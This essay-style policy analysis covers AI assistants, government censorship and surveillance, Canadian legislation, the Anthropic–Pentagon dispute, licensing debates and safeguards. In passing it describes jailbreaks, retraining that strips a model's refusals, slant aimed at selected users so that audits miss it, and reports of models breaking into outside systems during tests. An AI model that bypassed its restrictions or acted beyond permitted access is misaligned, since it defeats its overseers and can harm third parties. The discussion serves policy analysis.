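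In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, Geist (2026) argues against extending online harms law to assistants because a conversation with one is more like a private message or a search than a public post. An earlier Canadian bill exempted private messages and, with a narrow exception for child abuse, did not require companies to search for harmful content. The Justice Department cited both safeguards when it argued that the bill respected Canadians' constitutional rights. Geist warns that applying such a law to assistants could revive a dispute from 2021, when critics of a plan to require monitoring and rapid reports to the police feared that companies would report too many people.

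Innocent users have reason to fear being flagged, because attackers are so rare that most alarms would be false. If ten of an assistant's 10 million users were planning an attack, and software caught nine of them while wrongly flagging one user in a thousand, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Human reviewers could dismiss most of these, but only by reading thousands of innocent people's conversations. Reviewers would also tend to report doubtful cases if they expected to be blamed for missing a killer but not for a needless police visit.

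The government responded with Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced in June 2026. According to the text published by the Parliament of Canada, an assistant must interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill doesn't require providers to call the police, but they must tell a new regulator what criteria they use for contacting the police, "if any", and how many times they did so.

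*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times column republished by a civil liberties group, argues that the bill would make assistants refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police. This seems to misread the bill, which requires assistants to direct users to help but doesn't require them to send the conversations to anyone. The column argues more convincingly that software can't recognise dangerous conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones.

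By December 5, a parliamentary committee had almost finished hearing witnesses on the bill and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general has separately asked for a Criminal Code change to hold AI companies accountable.

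Another Canadian bill, C-22, could matter more for surveillance. It would let the government order electronic services to add built-in ways for the authorities to get data they are legally entitled to. *(Un)forced Errors*, from the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, warns that such orders could require companies to embed surveillance tools. The government could also make them keep metadata, such as the time of each connection, for up to a year. According to Lowey's *Federal Bill C-22 will facilitate cyberattacks on firms* (2026), the bill had passed the House of Commons and was going to the Senate in September.

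Preventing violence justifies some reporting, but it doesn't require giving officials access to the whole conversation log. A provider can report a specific threat and leave the police to seek a warrant for anything more. The risk is that a system that flags plans for violence and sends them to the police would need only a new instruction to do the same with plans for labor strikes.

### Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance

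Governments can also use a model to analyse information from other sources. This use was one of the issues in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department. The dispute did not concern access to users' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for "mass surveillance of Americans" and for "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the court's opinion as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept similar wording, and the company refused on February 26.

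Limiting a model to "lawful use" would rule out illegal spying but not all mass surveillance. American agencies can buy location and browsing data from commercial brokers, and a capable model could combine it into profiles of millions of people. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. The government has a respectable argument, since a supplier's private rules are no substitute for a law, and elected governments and courts normally decide what the military may do.

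On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. Anthropic challenged this in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws, as the company explained in its brief to one of them (Anthropic, 2026).

The courts reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in the first case, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The judge thought it inconsistent for the government to call Anthropic a potential saboteur while still seeking a contract with it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that on September 25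 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk to its systems. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options.

Neither ruling decided whether the Defense Department may use AI for mass surveillance. The dispute shows that a provider can refuse such work and stay in business, at least in a country where it has many other customers, but that it can lose a large customer by refusing. A government that buys only from companies with no such limits will end up with suppliers willing to do the work, without having to order any of them to do it.

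### Whether people censor themselves

Surveillance can change behaviour even if nobody reads the records. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. Views had been rising until June 2013, when news reports based on documents from Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views fell abruptly that month and continued to decline afterwards. Less sensitive articles showed no comparable change.

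This is good evidence that some people avoided lawful reading out of fear. It can't identify them, though, and interest in terrorism may have declined for other reasons. The study also covered a period of intense publicity about surveillance, whereas most people seldom think about who can read their conversations with an assistant.

Direct evidence about assistants is scarce. Dorri and Zwick suggest that people may hold back if they know an assistant will remember everything, but they haven't tested this. Several cases suggest otherwise. The administrator of the child-abuse sites used ChatGPT under an account that investigators could trace, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after OpenAI had banned the first. People who commit serious crimes may be unusually reckless, but the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment also viewed pornography through a tool that they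 knew logged their browsing.

A specific warning probably makes people more careful than a general awareness of logging does. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of an assistant's users that the police had obtained some conversations, then comparing how many political questions each half asked. If the warned group asked fewer political questions but kept asking about cooking and homework, that would be much better evidence than a fall in the readership of 48 articles.

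Self-censorship would do more damage with an assistant than with an encyclopedia in one respect, because users often have to describe a problem to get useful advice, whereas a Wikipedia reader can open an article without explaining why. A user who fears surveillance might leave out the most important fact, such as having taken part in an illegal strike, and get the wrong advice about being fired.

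### How surveillance and slant could reinforce each other

Conversation records could help a government decide whose answers to slant. Suppose 5% of users have asked questions that suggest they doubt an official account. The provider could use its records to slant only those users' answers on the subject, and an auditor with 1,000 new accounts might find nothing wrong. Without records, the provider would have to slant everyone's answers, and any auditor could find the slant.

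The provider could also see whether the slant worked. Suppose a user read that 20,000 people had marched and replied, "But my sister was there and it was huge." The assistant could offer another argument, and the log would record the user's next response. It would also record that the user's sister had gone to the march. Experiments have found little benefit from tailoring arguments, so the logs would probably be more useful for choosing whom to reassure and whom to investigate.

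Slanted answers could also help surveillance. Users who get a smooth answer instead of a refusal have no warning that the subject is sensitive, so they may reveal more.

Surveillance and propaganda can also work against each other. If a government arrested people over their questions to an assistant, others would stop asking it about politics, and the government would lose both candid information and chances to persuade the public.

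No documented case shows a government using one assistant for both propaganda and surveillance. Chinese assistants come closest, since audits have found slanted answers and the law requires providers to keep records and report illegal activity. But nobody has shown that a Chinese provider slants its answers according to a user's earlier questions, or that it passes on the names of people who ask about censored events. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either practice, because the slant would appear only in certain people's accounts and the reports would go only to the police.

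## Safeguards and the dispute over licensing AI

Opponents of AI licensing warn that a government that can hold back a model for safety reasons could use the same power to influence the model's answers. Supporters think some AI capabilities are too dangerous to leave to the companies that profit from them, and point out that a company can slant answers without government help. Both groups fear concentrated control over information but disagree about who is more likely to abuse it.

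### The case against licensing

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote in June 2026 that AI under government control "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality" (ANI, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System*). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to give the public a half stake in the largest AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock, not to a licensing proposal. Owning half of a company would probably give a government more control over it than licensing its products would, so his remark is a stronger argument against public ownership than against licensing.

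Sacks has since made a similar case against licensing. In August he called a proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That answers his economic objection but not the political one he made in November, when he argued that a federal department that approved every model would enable government pressure on what AI can say. In *The Federal Dept of AI?*, a post on a conservative blog, Sundance (2026) compared this to earlier official pressure on social media companies over misinformation.

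Sacks would leave AI safety to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But he was the White House's AI adviser when Trump signed the order against "woke AI", which sets political conditions on the models that federal agencies buy.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm owns stakes in AI companies, expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world". In a 2023 essay quoted by Fortune (2023), he warned against letting "the thought police suppress A.I." By December 2024 he was calling political control of AI "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media, and "maybe a million times", according to UnHerd (2024). The persuasion experiments don't support numbers like these. He also said that AI companies "were born as censorship machines" because of their employees' politics; if so, keeping the government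 out would not make their assistants' answers neutral.

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* points out that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz supported Trump partly over AI policy, and that Trump's administration then did a "much worse version" of what they had accused Biden of doing. The reversal embarrasses them but supports their warning, because it shows how quickly a government that promised to leave AI alone can start to control releases.

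Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, worries about companies as much as governments. "We are going to need a high diversity of AI assistants," he said in remarks published by the CFA Institute (2026), for the same reason that people need many news outlets. He doesn't think a single neutral assistant could solve the problem. "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system," he says in a talk quoted in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun accuses companies such as Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" and compares them to the authorities who resisted the printing press.

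*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an older and the most detailed version of the argument. It replied to a white paper that proposed licences for developing the most capable models. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a general-purpose computer, cannot be made impossible to misuse. A regulator that insisted on safety would therefore have to keep the full models from the public and allow only a restricted service, like ChatGPT. A few companies would keep the full versions and use them to build better ones, so their lead would grow. The board that decided who could join them would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Anyone who controlled a secret model through which most information passed could "shape what people believe" and censor whatever they liked.

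Howard would instead regulate risky uses of AI, for example by requiring companies to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during tests, which weakens his argument that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does no harm until somebody uses it. A rule that applied only to finished products would come too late to prevent some of the damage.

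### The case for public oversight

Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argues that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy models with capabilities that matter for national security. A company that misjudges such a model puts many people at risk without their consent. But the article criticises the White House for intervening without specific legal authority or concrete thresholds. It quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

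Some developers want formal rules too. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026 for a federal framework that would build on existing state laws. Opponents suspect such companies of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. On its site, Andreessen's firm, a16z, presents a podcast with Sacks, *David Sacks* (2025), as an exposé of a "regulatory capture playbook". This suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that helps a large company can still be a good one.

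Leaving AI unregulated doesn't make assistants neutral. The best evidence is Grok, whose owner changed its political answers without pressure from any government. American users have little legal protection against such changes by an owner. Ball and Hackemann note that the First Amendment would probably stop the government from ordering censorship but may partly protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

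### From a weapons test to political answers

A government can check models for dangerous capabilities without gaining the power to dictate their answers. Suppose a law requires a developer to delay any model that completes more than 10 of 100 specified hacking tasks. The testers would need access to the model and an agency would need the power to delay it, but neither would need to know how it answers political questions. A company that disputes the score could ask a court to order another test.

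An official who wanted to influence political answers would also need the discretion to hold back a model that had passed, or a test so vague that passing was a matter of opinion. Delay would have to hurt the company more than changing the answers would. The official would still need leverage after release, because the company could otherwise restore the old answers by editing the system prompt. The review of the company's next model might be enough.

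In a country with independent courts, the official would also have to keep the demand secret, because it would probably be illegal. Chinese officials don't have to, since the published rules include the political conditions.

The American reviews of 2026 met several of these conditions. Officials had and used broad discretion, delay was expensive, and the government kept its framework secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects a system of advance approval to punish companies that politicians dislike, and considers the risk especially high for products that can create expressive content. Critics quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* fear that officials would block "woke" models or threaten to block models to extract other favours. These are predictions, and nobody has shown that a model's political answer affected its release.

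The risk would remain without a licensing law, because the Commerce Department used existing export controls to take two models away from the public. A law could narrow officials' discretion by setting a threshold, a deadline and a right of appeal. For example, if a model could go on sale after 30 days unless the agency gave written reasons for blocking it, officials could not threaten a company by withholding an answer. The drawback is that a slow agency might let a dangerous model through.

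Opponents have a good reply: a permanent agency would outlast the people who designed it. A later government could add "harmful misinformation" or "ideological bias" to the hacking test, and the agency would already have the staff and the power to delay. The threat a licensing system poses to free speech therefore depends largely on how hard it is to expand the list of things it tests. A list that only the legislature can change is much safer than one that an official can change by memo.

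### What each safeguard can block

No single measure covers all five links in the scenario.

| Safeguard | Link it addresses | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Approval, slant and surveillance | Slant can remain in the downloaded model |
| Several providers | Slant | One authority, or the same training text, can affect all of them |
| Published prompts and rules | Slant | They don't reveal everything the model learned in training |
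| Independent audits | Slant | They miss omissions that all models share and slant aimed at selected users |
| Written bans with judicial review | Approval | Officials can make requests that nobody reports |
| Confidentiality and deletion | Surveillance | Courts and governments can make exceptions |
| Providers' own rules on seizing power | Slant and surveillance | The provider can change them |
| Teaching users about slant | Belief change | Recognising slant may not protect people from it |

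Perhaps only the last measure in the table directly reduces reliance. A government can get people to use an approved assistant by making it good and free.

### Open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately. The government can't recall the copies, the developer can't change their answers overnight, and the user's questions don't enter a company's log. These advantages are smaller for people who use a copy on somebody else's server, because the operator can read what they type.

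Downloading a model doesn't remove slant that its developer trained into it. The Qwen models that Yang and colleagues found reframing sensitive events were all open-weight. China's national standard makes such trained-in slant likely because it tests the model's direct output.

Other developers can try to remove the slant by retraining the model. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version answered these questions and reasoned roughly as well as the original. This is good evidence that retraining can remove refusals, but Perplexity designed both the retraining and the test.

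Retraining should work best where the model still contains the facts and has only learned to withhold them. If the original developer filtered the facts out before pretraining, someone has to add them back. Ball and Hackemann cite a "mainstream values corpus", developed by the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily*, as an example of the text that Chinese officials consider safe for training. Removing reframed answers is even harder, because developers must first agree on what a faithful answer would include. Retraining can also backfire, as with the model adapted for Ukrainians that was less resistant to Russian narratives than one adapted for Russians.

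A government can also make open-weight models hard to get. Ball and Hackemann report that Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in 2023. People can still pass copies to each other, but the Beijing students' lack of interest in free access to foreign news suggests that most users probably would not bother.

The strongest objection to open-weight models is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. The same kind of retraining that removes refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square could remove refusals to help with a weapon. LeCun thinks people exaggerate these dangers, but the recent hacking incidents make his view harder to accept for the most capable models.

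The two sides may be able to avoid part of this conflict if a government restricts the release of only the most capable models. People could still use somewhat weaker open models to check an approved assistant, since a model doesn't need to be good at finding software flaws to tell a user how many people marched in a protest. This would fail if open models fell so far behind that nobody kept a copy, or if the government repeatedly lowered the capability threshold for restrictions.

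### Several providers

LeCun's argument for many assistants resembles what Fisher and colleagues (2025, cited in Ball and Hackemann) call "Neutrality Through Diversity". No assistant can be fully neutral, but users who can choose among several with different leanings can correct for some of the slant. Besley and Prat's theory gives another reason to have many providers, since a government has to pay more to silence more of them. Both arguments hold only if the providers are independent, and China's hundreds of approved services are not.

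A large market's rules can also influence what assistants say in other countries. Ball and Hackemann point out that training a separate model for each country is expensive, so a company might apply the strictest government's rules to all its users. Google and other companies have censored their products for China in the past. The leading American assistants don't officially operate there, which limits this pressure for now, but a company that wanted to enter the market would face it.

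LeCun promotes Project Tapestry, in which partners in different countries would train a shared open model that each country could then adapt. This would help countries that can't afford to build their own model. But if the shared model lacked a fact, every assistant built on it would lack that fact too unless somebody added it, and comparing the assistants would not reveal the omission.

### Disclosure and audits

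Publishing system prompts makes crude instructions easier to catch, as happened with Grok in February 2025. But a published prompt can't reveal habits the model learned in post-training, and users can't easily check that it is the prompt in use.

Ball and Hackemann therefore want developers to release their training policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. This helps when the company is the problem, but a government that wants to influence a model can learn more about it from the disclosures, so they also need to reach somebody outside the government.

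Auditors can also test a model without anyone's cooperation. Ball and Hackemann argue that existing tests are too narrow. Many cover only Chinese censorship or the American left and right, so a model could pass them and still favour the government of Thailand. Ball and Hackemann propose standard tests that cover many countries, measure authoritarian slant separately from left–right slant, and are updated as events change. Updates matter because a company can train its model to pass a fixed list of questions.

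Better questions won't reveal slant that appears only in some people's accounts, such as those of the 5% of doubters in the earlier example. Auditors could look for it by asking volunteers to enter the same questions in their own accounts. A group of 20 randomly chosen volunteers would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one affected user, and a group of 100 would have a chance of over 99%. But people who distrust the government may be the least willing to show an auditor their chats, and the auditor would still have to distinguish the slant from ordinary variation in the answers.

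### Legal limits on officials

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to grant that power only temporarily and to require disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override the decision. These limits would apply whichever law the government used, including export controls.

The First Amendment already forbids officials to coerce companies over speech. A written ban on political conditions could add a clear right for companies to sue and a duty for officials to record what they ask for. A record would address the problem in *Murthy v. Missouri*, where the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure had caused the removals that hurt them. Congress could also let users see the record after a delay.

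A company may never use its right to sue if it would rather change a few of its assistant's answers than fight its regulator. A ban that covered only conditions for release would not affect the government's purchasing rules. A written ban would offer little protection in a country without independent courts.

### Confidential conversations

A law could give conversations with assistants the legal privilege they now lack, so that courts could not normally use a person's questions as evidence against them. Legislators would presumably make exceptions for threats to life, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, and a government could later widen those exceptions.

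Deletion gives stronger protection, because nobody can seize a log that no longer exists. But users lose the assistant's memory, and investigators lose evidence of real crimes. A court can also override a promise to delete, as one did in the *New York Times* lawsuit, so a privilege would need to be paired with a limit on forced retention.

### Rules against helping to seize power

Some providers train their models to refuse certain requests from the powerful. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its model Claude should behave. It says Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Like *AI-Enabled Coups*, it argues that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the people involved are still accountable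 to courts or elections, and whether they are acting openly.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which serves a similar purpose, has listed human agency among its five main values since October 2026. That principle is much broader, and OpenAI sets the limits within which its models apply it.

These rules might make a model refuse to sort a list of citizens by loyalty. They are much less likely to stop it from giving a slanted answer about the size of a protest, because the instruction behind that answer looks like an ordinary request to use official figures. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but not all its specialised ones, and a government might prefer a specialised one. Above all, a provider can later retrain a model to obey the illegitimate orders it was trained to refuse.

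### Alignment methods as tools for censors

In AI research, alignment means making a model behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann argue that its methods work equally well for bad intentions. Developers can teach a model to withhold instructions for building a bomb, and a censor can use the same technique to withhold the history of a massacre. Techniques that make restrictions harder to bypass help both developers and censors.

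Their best evidence comes from China. According to reports they cite, the regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, well above the 2,000 in the national standard, along with 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. This takes much the same form as the refusal training that other companies use for weapons and self-harm.

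Ball and Hackemann classify a restriction as misuse only in clear cases, where it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge it. They limit the term this way because societies disagree about matters such as hate speech. They also want alignment research to continue. They mention cases in which people died by suicide after conversations with poorly aligned chatbots, and they expect the need for alignment to grow as AI systems act with less supervision.

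Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. One view is that they are a kind of "freedom insurance", much like the tools that get around the Great Firewall, and that making models harder to trick weakens this insurance. But it is poor insurance, because users have to know that the model is withholding something before they can try to trick it, and jailbreaks work just as well for someone who wants to build a bomb.

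The best reply to Ball and Hackemann is that censors don't need alignment research. A government can block foreign assistants, delete web pages and put a keyword filter in front of any model, and China did much of this long before assistants existed. Alignment methods can also undo censorship, as when Perplexity used post-training to remove DeepSeek's refusals.

That reply shows that censorship would continue without alignment methods, but these methods may still make a difference. Post-training can hide a fact without the visible error message that a keyword filter produces. So researchers who publish a better way to control a model's answers could reasonably publish a way to detect its use too, such as a test that compares the model before and after training.
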